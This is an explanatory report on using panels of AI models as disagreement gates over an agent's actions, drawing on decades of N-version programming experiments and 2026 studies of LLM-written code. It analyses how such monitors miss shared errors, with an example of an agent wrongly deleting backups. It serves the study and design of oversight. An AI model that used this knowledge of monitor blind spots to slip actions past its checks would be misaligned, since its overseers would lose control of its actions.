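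Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a system on this principle to translate questions about US geography into database queries. It follows earlier work on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. The system considered every translation rule consistent with its training examples, rather than choosing the single best one, and answered only if all of them gave the same result. For example, after learning "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can translate "area of Ohio" because every consistent rule gives the same translation. In their mathematical setting, comparing two suitably random rules is enough to check them all.

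On the 280 test questions, every answer the system gave was right, but it produced a full query for only 59% of them. The best conventional system of the time reached 91.1% on both accuracy and coverage. Khani and colleagues suggest using their method as a first filter and sending the remaining questions to people.

Their guarantee depends on the true rule belonging to the family the program considers. If it does, and the training examples are correct, the true rule is always among those consistent with the examples. This condition didn't strictly hold for the geography questions, although the answers were still all correct. A panel of three commercial models has no such guarantee, because nobody chose the models so that one of them would always be right, and they may all misread the same directory name.

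*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related guarantee based on probabilities. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and is less likely to accept it if some models assign it a low probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where the operator chooses s in advance. If two of three models would delete the restore points only once in 1,000 runs, while the third nearly always would, then with s = 2 and R = 10 the combined system deletes them in at most 1% of runs. The method needs each model's probability for any proposed output, and it abstains often if sound models tend to produce different outputs. The guarantee is weak if all the models are likely to make the deletion.

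### Is one model always right?

When the premise fails on some inputs, the gate's miss rate is at most the share of inputs on which every model is wrong. That share varies widely between tests. In *BioEVAL* (2026), every model missed 1 of 359 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. On 98.4% of questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a unanimity gate would have let through at most 1.6% wrong answers, but it would have stopped whenever any model dissented. A majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were right were often outnumbered.

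Multiple-choice tests make the premise look safer than it is, because among many models one may guess the right option. When Chen gave 52 models 130 GPQA questions with listed options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model tested got the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) wrong, though at least one model had answered each of those 10 correctly in multiple-choice form. On difficult programming problems, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63. An agent composing a command has no list of options either, so the higher figures are probably the better guide. A typical gate also uses far fewer models than these tests did, and removing models can raise but not lower the share of inputs that all the remaining models get wrong.

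Some apparent joint failures are mistakes in the answer key. In the image test, the models unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of questions, which is close to the rate of labelling errors other researchers have reported for that benchmark. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which four models agreed on an answer marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. The other four were real shared mistakes. In one, all four models followed the same textbook convention and gave an energy per mole, when the key had it per gram.

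### How many trials a claim needs

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a larger panel fails together, so an operator who wants to claim a low rate has to measure it directly. If the true rate of shared failures is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that r is below 0.1%, the operator needs enough trials without a shared failure that this chance would be at most 5% if r were 0.1%. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3,000. A single shared failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

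Chen found no joint failures in 130 questions, but with a test that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Each trial also takes work, because someone has to check whether the action was right even when the models agreed. Checking only the disagreements would never reveal a shared mistake. Steps from the same task aren't independent trials, because one misreading can affect all of them. As a result, 150 tasks of 20 steps provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate tasks. If a developer updates one of the models, the earlier trials no longer describe the panel in use.

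Estimating the rate from a formula takes less data but relies on the formula being right. Liu found that a few hundred labelled problems were enough to estimate the models' accuracy and correlation. On OlympiadBench, another set of mathematics problems, the formula predicted that all four models would agree on a wrong answer 2.2% of the time, but the measured rate was 4.0%.

Even a well-supported rate of 0.1% may be too high for a busy agent. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would get about ten shared mistakes past the gate daily. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

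## Programs written by separate human teams

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming in 1978. In its usual form, a computer runs all N programs on the same input, and a voting program selects the majority output if the outputs differ.

Separately written programs were appealing because, if they failed independently, a few ordinary ones could make one very reliable system. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe proposals based on this idea. Some supporters wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and counting every agreement as correct, which would save working out the right answers by hand. Others expected voting to make up for less reliable programs, and someone had suggested buying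 versions by mail order from hobbyists. These proposals all assumed that shared wrong answers would be very rare, which nobody had properly tested. Two earlier experiments had treated agreement as proof of correctness, so they could easily have missed a mistake that both programs made.

### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson had students at their universities write 27 Pascal programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program decided whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. It read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, tested 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed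 ambiguities in it. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers.

The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. They could use any textbook, because separate companies might also consult the same one. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs for debugging. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program.

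They then ran every version on one million random inputs. For each input, a program returned the launch decision and the intermediate results behind it, 241 values in all. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any value differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about 20 years to occur in service.

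The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1%), and the average program failed on about 700. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the remaining 119.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. Given the measured failure rate of each version, independence predicts about 127 in a million inputs. To test whether the excess could be luck, Knight and Leveson computed

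z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of joint failures, n the number of inputs and P the chance under independence that two or more versions fail on an input. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. They got 100.51.

They found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In four versions, the programmer compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision, slightly different angles can have cosines that count as equal. This fault made each version fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. In another case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and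 the first failed every time the second did. Failures caused by the same misconception can therefore overlap almost not at all or completely, depending on the surrounding code.

### What a comparison would have caught

Knight and Leveson's counts also show how well a gate would have worked on these programs. The table gives failures per million inputs, averaged over every possible pair or trio of the 27 versions.

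| Arrangement | What has to happen | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | It fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, stop on any difference | Both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, majority vote | At least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| Three versions, stop on any difference | All three fail | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

The observed figures for two and three versions are upper limits on the wrong outputs that get through, because two versions can fail on the same input but give different outputs. On average, a second version would have caught at least 98% of the first one's failures, compared with 99.95% if failures were independent. The experiment refutes independence beyond reasonable doubt, but the failure correlation for a randomly drawn pair is only about 0.02, so comparison still worked well. Adding a third version cut the upper limit by another factor of 12.

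Some pairs could fail together far more often than the average pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. An operator who used version 20 to check version 8 might have caught none of version 8's failures. The two programmers lived on opposite sides of the country and had different teachers, but that did not prevent the shared failures.

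### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph repeatedly criticized the experiment. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted the criticisms and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and said 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that those tests only checked whether a program could enter the experiment, after its programmer had already tested it, and that their programs were better than those from UCLA. In Chen and Avizienis's original trial, which used seven programs and 32 inputs, groups of three programs failed on 10% of inputs. In a later UCLA experiment with 18 programs, the rate was 20%, though the inputs may have been unusually hard. The rate for Knight and Leveson's groups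 of three was about 0.004%.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long, while the one for their own flight-control experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that they had deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out how to solve the problem. The longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

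The UCLA flight-control experiment could not contradict the finding about joint failures in the launch programs, because the UCLA team had not published how often its programs failed together. The results had seemed to conflict because only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance. But voting compares outputs, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in the launch programs came from faults that looked unrelated.

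Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their outputs were all different. Joseph objected that such a system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. This objection matters most for a disagreement gate, which blocks an action when the outputs differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed, since otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. They are right about a flight-control computer, which must keep working. Joseph's definition is the better measure of a gate's misses, but false alarms must also be counted, since a gate that blocked every action would have no misses.

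Both sides used students as programmers, which Knight and Leveson called the real weakness of all the experiments. They doubted, though, that professionals would make more varied mistakes. In their own experiment, a program by someone with over ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

Their conclusion was also narrower than people often assume. They had shown that separately written programs did not fail independently on one problem, and they advised against trusting reliability figures that assume independence. US regulators require that critical aircraft systems fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee that.

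### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

No one has to copy or talk for two programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly written version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this gives

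P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The second, the variance of θ, measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across the inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, perhaps because of a confusing clause in the specification. Half of all programmers would get each hard input wrong, and nobody would get the rest wrong. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. But they both fail on an average of a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.5.

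A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. If every input had θ = 0.5, the programs would fail half the time, but their failures would be independent. The failures of very reliable programs are strongly dependent if they occur only on a few notoriously hard inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no more than 10% of programmers get any given input wrong. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five.

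On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding programs makes a majority vote less reliable. At θ = 0.6, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Adding programs still helps a rule that stops on any difference, because all three are wrong only 22% of the time.

Programs can fail together on inputs that don't look hard to the programmer. Bishop describes one way this can happen, called error masking, in which unrelated faults show up on the same inputs. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true, and a fault makes it miscalculate one of them. The error can affect the output only when all the other conditions are false. If that happens on 5% of inputs, the errors of two separately written programs can only appear on that same 5%. Even if the internal errors are independent, the programs then fail together 1/0.05,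 or 20, times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent. The launch specification contains many such "or" steps, and Bishop calculates that masking could raise its joint failures by a factor of 10 to 100. The experiment may therefore have been close to a worst case, and its excess of joint failures may not all be due to programmers thinking alike.

Most shared faults in the early experiments came from the specification. Where it was incomplete or ambiguous, separate programmers filled the gap the same way. In a project on software for nuclear reactor protection, testing found no design faults in the three programs, which were written by good programmers in England, Norway and Finland. Every fault it did find came from the requirements, and two of these faults occurred in two of the three programs. An ambiguous directory name such as `/backups/active/` can mislead a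 panel of models in the same way.

### Different methods and negative correlation

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same pool of possible programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in 1989. As van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, sets out, if teams A and B use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and

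P(both fail) = E θ_A · E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

When the two versions are written with different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose half the programs written with method A fail on a particular 1% of inputs, and half of those written with method B fail on a different 1%. The independence term is still 0.0025%, but the covariance is −0.0025%, so the two versions never fail on the same input. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the covariance equals the earlier variance and using a second method gives no benefit.

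Two programs can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In a follow-up to the reactor project, researchers switched on faults one at a time in two programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. According to Bishop, the rates ranged from far above what independence would predict to far below it. In the pairs far below it, a fault in one program could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the matching fault in the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two outputs could never be wrong at once. A panel could get the same effect by pairing a model that tends to act too readily with one that tends to hold back too often, though the gate would then stop many good actions.

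The covariance depends on where each method goes wrong, and methods that look very different may still go wrong in much the same places. Bishop reports that the choice of programming language had little effect on shared specification and design faults. Van der Meulen found that pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) gave only a little extra protection. By the same reasoning, a record of being right where the agent is wrong is a stronger reason to add a model to a panel than the fact that a different company built it.

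### Later experiments

NASA sponsored a larger test of the idea, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Sixty programmers at four universities produced 20 versions of an aircraft navigation program. The program estimates acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed, so it must first determine which ones are working.

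Bishop reports that voting among three versions gave an average improvement of only a factor of four over a single version. Most sets of three outvoted every failure, but about one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. Near-identical faults limited the gain the most, and they came from misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem itself. Two quite different faults also caused many joint failures, because both were in the code that detects broken sensors. Both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed, whichever way the program misjudged it.

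The NASA programs also produced many identical wrong answers. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, used versions from before final testing, when some still failed on more than half of inputs. In 15 of 500 tests, eight of 17 versions returned the same wrong answer. Each output compared was three real numbers, so the matches can't be explained by a small set of possible answers. When the versions in a group differed greatly in quality, the best one alone did better than any voting scheme.

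In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program in C from a corrected specification, with much better results. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs, and 30 of them never failed. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. There were 57 joint failures, each involving two versions. About 63 would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates, so on this measure the failures overlapped no more than expected by chance. This is weak evidence about programmers in general, however, because nearly all the failures were in three programs. All 57 joint failures also involved one badly written version, in which the team had hard-coded results for particular test cases.

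Cai and colleagues first estimated that three versions would fail about 15,000 times less often than one, but that figure is too high for a majority vote. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each joint failure affected only one trio. Each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios, and when both versions fail together, the vote can fail in all 32. With that correction, three voting versions would fail about 460 times less often than one. The paper's final range of 900 to 20,000 times includes the same uncorrected division. A pair that stops whenever its two versions differ does better than the vote, with at most one undetected failure for every 1,370 failures of a single version.

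The study also compared faults that testing had removed from the two sets of programs. Eleven of the NASA teams had forgotten to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits, and four of the Hong Kong teams made the same mistake 17 years later. In both projects, related faults were most frequent in the display module, which was one of the easiest parts, so an easy step can have a high θ too. Thirteen of the Hong Kong teams made an error in setting the display mode, possibly because nobody gave such a simple task much attention.

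Van der Meulen studied far more programs, using over 2.5 million submissions to about 1,500 problems from an online programming competition. Automated tests compared the programs on thousands of inputs per problem. Pairing reliable programs cut undetected failures by a factor of roughly 100 on average, and pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently. The programs were small and little is known about who wrote them, but the average reduction is close to the factor of at least 54 found for pairs of the launch programs.

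Commercial software gives similar evidence. Van der Meulen summarizes work by Ilir Gashi, who took reported bugs from four database products and checked whether each bug also affected the other three products. Very few affected two products, and none caused failures in more than two. However, bug reports can't show how often a failure happens in use. The companies had also developed these products separately for years, with far more freedom than a team working from a fixed specification.

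### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs that vote would usually be more reliable than one outstanding program made with the same total effort, even if the three share some failures. He expected the advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked the second part of this claim against the existing data. With all 27 launch programs included, a single version failed 19 times as often as three versions that vote. They then removed the worst programs one by one to imitate a better development process. The ratio fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after 15. Very few failures were left to count by then, but the general direction supports Hatton.

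In the NASA programs, by contrast, voting helped more when single versions were less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues compared six conditions that differed in how many sensors had failed. Voting improved on single versions by factors of 2 to 5 in the four conditions where those versions were most reliable, and by factors of 12 and 64 in the other two. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which way the trend will go, so Hatton's advice isn't safe as a general rule.

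One reason for the NASA pattern could be that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. Bishop describes a German experiment on reactor shutdown software in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Separate teams are likely to share faults of that kind. If AI models improve in the same way, a gate will let fewer errors through but catch a smaller share of the errors the models still make.

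### Aircraft, railways and the safe state

The closest precedents for a disagreement gate are paired computers that stop when their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe two that were in service in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. The programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system compared their outputs continuously. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system disconnected, but the crew could still fly and land with backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the points and signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

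Both systems had a safe state to enter when their programs disagreed, so neither had to determine which program was right. The advice in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which van der Meulen quotes, depends on whether a system has such a state. If it does, designers can require full agreement and send the system to the safe state otherwise, typically with just two versions of the program. If it doesn't, they have to use majority voting or a similar method to choose an output. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a system without a safe state, such as one that keeps an aircraft flying, so they counted detected failures as failures too.

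Some designs add equipment so that the system can shut down safely. In a later Airbus system that Bishop describes, one computer monitors another, and the pair shuts down if they disagree by too much. Other pairs, running a different mix of software, then take over. In Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, two different computer systems each control a separate shutdown mechanism, and either can stop the reactor alone, without any comparison of outputs. A panel in which any one reviewer can veto an action works on the same principle and has the same drawback, because a single false alarm is enough to stop everything.

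Comparing outputs was also easier in these systems than it is for an agent's actions. Signals are on or off, and a flap position is a number with a tolerance. New readings arrive constantly, so a small difference often disappears by itself, which is why the A310 could wait before disconnecting. By contrast, a proposed deletion stays the same however long the gate waits. Even railway systems sometimes have two right answers. If two trains approach a junction, the system can hold either one, so two sound programs may choose differently. Bishop's remedy is to make the programs agree on such decisions as they run, but this constrains their designs and may make them less diverse.

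Blocking an agent that is about to delete old backups is usually safe. But if the agent is halfway through moving a customer database and has already taken the old copy offline, blocking its next command would prolong the outage, and letting it run could lose data. The gate therefore has to compare the models' outputs before the old copy goes offline, or have a tested way to bring that copy back.

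## Programs written by different AI models

N-version programming was expensive because every extra version needed another team. AI coding agents have removed most of that cost, and in the summer of 2026 three research groups used them to retest whether separately written programs fail together. Their results are directly relevant to disagreement gates because the programs were written by the kind of models that a gate's panel would use.

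### The launch interceptor experiment repeated

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model tried to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

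The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

The AI programs' ratio of 3.7 is lower than that of the students' programs, whose 1,255 joint failures were ten times the expected number, but both ratios count an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 student programs failed on any one input. Ron and colleagues' totals imply that 18 of the 48 AI programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and that a single pair of programs accounts for the other ten joint failures.

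Using a different company's coding tool gave little protection. In 158 of the pairs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. Among all pairs, including those where at least one program never failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 10% of pairs from different tools and 15% of pairs from the same tool.

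### The wrong circle

The main shared fault was a geometry mistake. One of the 15 launch conditions depends on whether three points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius, and another uses the same calculation. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. The faulty programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle around three points differs from the circle through all three when the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 5 and the second has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program that uses the second circle reports that they don't. The error rarely changes the final output, so it is easy to miss in testing. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing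 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle fault fits "hard" better, because the condition is clear and the programs took a shortcut that doesn't always work. Ron and colleagues also found a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles. A programmer can measure the inside angle at a point, which is at most 180 degrees, or allow angles up to 360. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rule for comparing numbers with limited precision makes them differ in very close cases. This difference caused programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to fail.

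### Voting and stopping on the same data

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and had each trio vote. Average failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One very bad program exaggerates the gain from voting. It failed 10,469 times, 56% of all failures by the 48 programs, and voting easily corrects such an outlier. Without that program, voting cuts the average number of failures only from 173 to 123. The program had about a 12% chance of passing the 200 tests required to enter the experiment. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs use the wrong circle. This happened in 5,406 trios, nearly a third of all trios, and each failed 419 times.

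The same data show how many failures a rule that stops on any difference would have missed. The table compares these results with those for the 1986 programs, in average failures per million inputs.

| Arrangement | What has to happen | Human programs (1986) | AI programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | It fails | 702 | 387 |
| Two versions, stop on any difference | Both fail | 13 | 57 |
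| Three versions, majority vote | At least two fail | 37 | 131 |
| Three versions, stop on any difference | All three fail | 1.1 | 20 |

The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs but shared far more of their failures. A second human program would have caught at least 98% of the first one's failures on average, compared with 85% for a second AI program. Each group includes one program that failed about 10,000 times, so these outliers don't explain the difference. The figures for stopping are again upper limits, but programs that share the circle fault get the same condition wrong, so their outputs probably match.

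Stopping still worked much better than voting. A pair could let a wrong output through only if both programs failed on the same input, which happened in 154 of 1,128 pairs. All three programs failed on the same input in 816 of 17,296 trios, or 5%. Any panel with one of the 27 faultless programs would have let no wrong output through, however many of its other programs used the wrong circle. An average pair would have stopped on only about 660 inputs in a million, and the first program was right on about half of those.

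It isn't clear that AI models are more reliable programmers than people. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that later experiments with human programmers also had far lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, perhaps because their programmers were students.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification can't show how common such overlaps are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models each wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, giving up to 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

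To measure the benefit of voting, they define redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent failures that a vote actually delivers:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R is reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem. R_single is the average for the programs in the group, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is what the vote's reliability would be if the programs failed independently. With five programs, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Effectiveness was 0.44, so independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95. The starting 0.88 looks high, because only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test by the study's own counts. The comparisons between kinds of group are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

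| Programs that vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of models. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs. Programs from a weaker pair, Ministral-3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse when voting than they did alone.

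No mixed group was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.98 alone, and the best pair, GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. This is a good reason not to have models vote, but it doesn't rule out a gate, because there a weaker model can block GPT-OSS-120B's answer but can't replace it with a wrong one.

Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both programs in a pair failed with the number expected by chance. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

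Some of these joint failures would not get past a gate. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that, on one problem, many used a slow method and timed out on the same large inputs. A program that times out returns no answer, so a gate has nothing to let through.

In another problem, by contrast, the same misconception made programs fail on different inputs. The task was to decide from a grid's layout whether values on it were connected, but many programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. The 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, most caused by this misconception. Comparing such programs on many inputs would soon reveal a difference, but a gate compares agents on one situation at a time, and they might agree on that one.

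### Human and AI programs compared

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared AI programs with human ones written before AI coding was common. They took human solutions to three small problems about numbers from an online contest site, keeping one per author in each language. After filtering, they had 15,295, 2,840 and 935 human programs for the three problems. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each problem, of which between 6,385 and 17,852 were usable.

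They used van der Meulen's measure, which is the failure rate of a single program divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. To compare pools of equal quality, they removed the worst programs until the average failure rate reached a chosen level.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One human, one AI | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
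| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

AI pairs did far better than human pairs on the first problem, which concerns the length of a number sequence, but worse on the second, which involves checking whether one number divides the factorial of another. Mixed pairs did best on both. Human and AI programs tended to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for the first problem, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. In some pools, human and AI programs failed together less often than they would if their failures were independent, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. This is a reason to send important disagreements to a person rather than another model, although people who now work with AI may share more of its mistakes.

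On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, pairs of human-written programs were 2,093 times more reliable than a single program, compared with 1,206 times for AI pairs, at an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Most of the improvement comes from having very few faulty programs in the pool. With only 99 tests, a pool this reliable can contain at most about one faulty program in a thousand, so a pair would do about 1,010 times better than a single program even if all the faulty ones failed on the same test. The AI result is only slightly above that minimum, so the faulty AI programs must have failed on much the same tests.

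Before this filtering, the failure rate was above one fifth on 98 of the 99 tests for the commercial models' programs, but on only four tests for human programs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models could not meet detailed requirements such as the exact output format, even where their calculations were sound.

### Which kinds of variety helped

In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, changing the model helped more than changing the prompt, and all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Programs from different models also looked less alike. In C++, their average similarity was 0.55, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.76 for programs from the same model. But code that looks different can still fail on the same inputs, so text similarity is a poor way to choose a panel.

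Evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages reduces joint failures. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit, but Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues found a large benefit on the 3n+1 problem, where pairing AI programs in C++ and Java cut joint failures by a factor of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for AI programs drawn without regard to language. That result comes from a single problem and a pool with few faulty programs, so it deserves less weight than an average over 224 problems.

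Having a model write the same program in a second language can still expose errors specific to the first. *PerfArena* (2026) tested models on the same contest problems in up to seven languages. In 139 cases, a model failed in at least one language, but it failed in every language in only six of those cases. Each model had one attempt per language, so some of the difference is luck, and some failures were timeouts in slower languages.

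Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, also made the AI programs in Almeida and colleagues' study fail together less often on two problems. However, the number of usable programs for Factovisors fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature did not affect how well AI programs complemented human ones.

### Unclear instructions

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly sampled one model at a time to test how often unclear instructions lead to the same wrong reading each time. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

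In one study, three models each wrote ten programs for every task, and the researchers counted the tasks on which all ten of a model's programs behaved identically and were wrong. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, this happened on 10% to 16% of the original tasks. It happened on 23% to 55% of tasks when the instructions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Self-consistency, which checks whether a model's own answers agree, would not have detected any of these errors.

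Resolving the disagreements between programs didn't remove the errors they shared. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a clarifying question whenever its programs disagreed, and another model that knew the intended behaviour answered. On the ambiguous tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% it reached with the original instructions. But the share of tasks on which its programs all agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from 23% to 49%. The questions covered only the points on which the programs differed, which were sometimes details, and not the basic misreading they all shared. A person who responds to a gate's alarm by choosing between two proposals could likewise miss an error that both contain.

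In one study, programs from different models disagreed more often when the task was ambiguous, but not by enough to make disagreement a dependable sign of ambiguity. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous and measured how often pairs of programs from five models differed in which tests they passed. The rate rose from 51% to 57% on one set of tasks and from 31% to 36% on another. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

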